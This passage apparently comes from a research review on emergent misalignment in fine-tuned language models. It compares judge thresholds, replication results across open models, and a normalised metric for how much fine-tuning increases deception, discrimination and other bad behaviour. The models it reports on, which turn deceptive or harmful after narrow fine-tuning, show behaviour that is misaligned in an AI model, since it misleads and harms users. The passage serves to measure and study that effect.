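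Other groups use different rules. Wang and colleagues counted malicious, illegal or unethical content as misaligned, but not a mere wish for more power. Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a small change in the threshold could reclassify many answers at once. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), changing the threshold altered the absolute rates but not the pattern of change after fine-tuning. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies. Even within a study, the judge adds error. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between their judge's scores and human scores.

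Emergent misalignment doesn't always replicate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it in GPT-4o but in only two of 12 open models when they required consistent results across repeated training runs. Larger models were more susceptible, and the misalignment appeared late, so stopping training early often avoided it. Evans, by contrast, reported that misalignment rose gradually and that models trained on insecure code differed from those trained on secure code early in training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that superficial features of the data affected it strongly. Controlling for the length of the answers also removed most of the quick recovery that models had seemed to make when trained on good data.

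*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares 104 combinations of eight open models and 13 datasets under one procedure. It measures each behaviour by how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning used up:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. If deceptive answers rose from 60% to 76%, Δ would be 0.16 / 0.40, or 0.4. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The fine-tuning method may have left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture unchanged.

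Misalignment rates on the eight standard questions tracked the fine-tuned models' overall damage fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were a much worse guide to the kind of damage. Averaged across the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.
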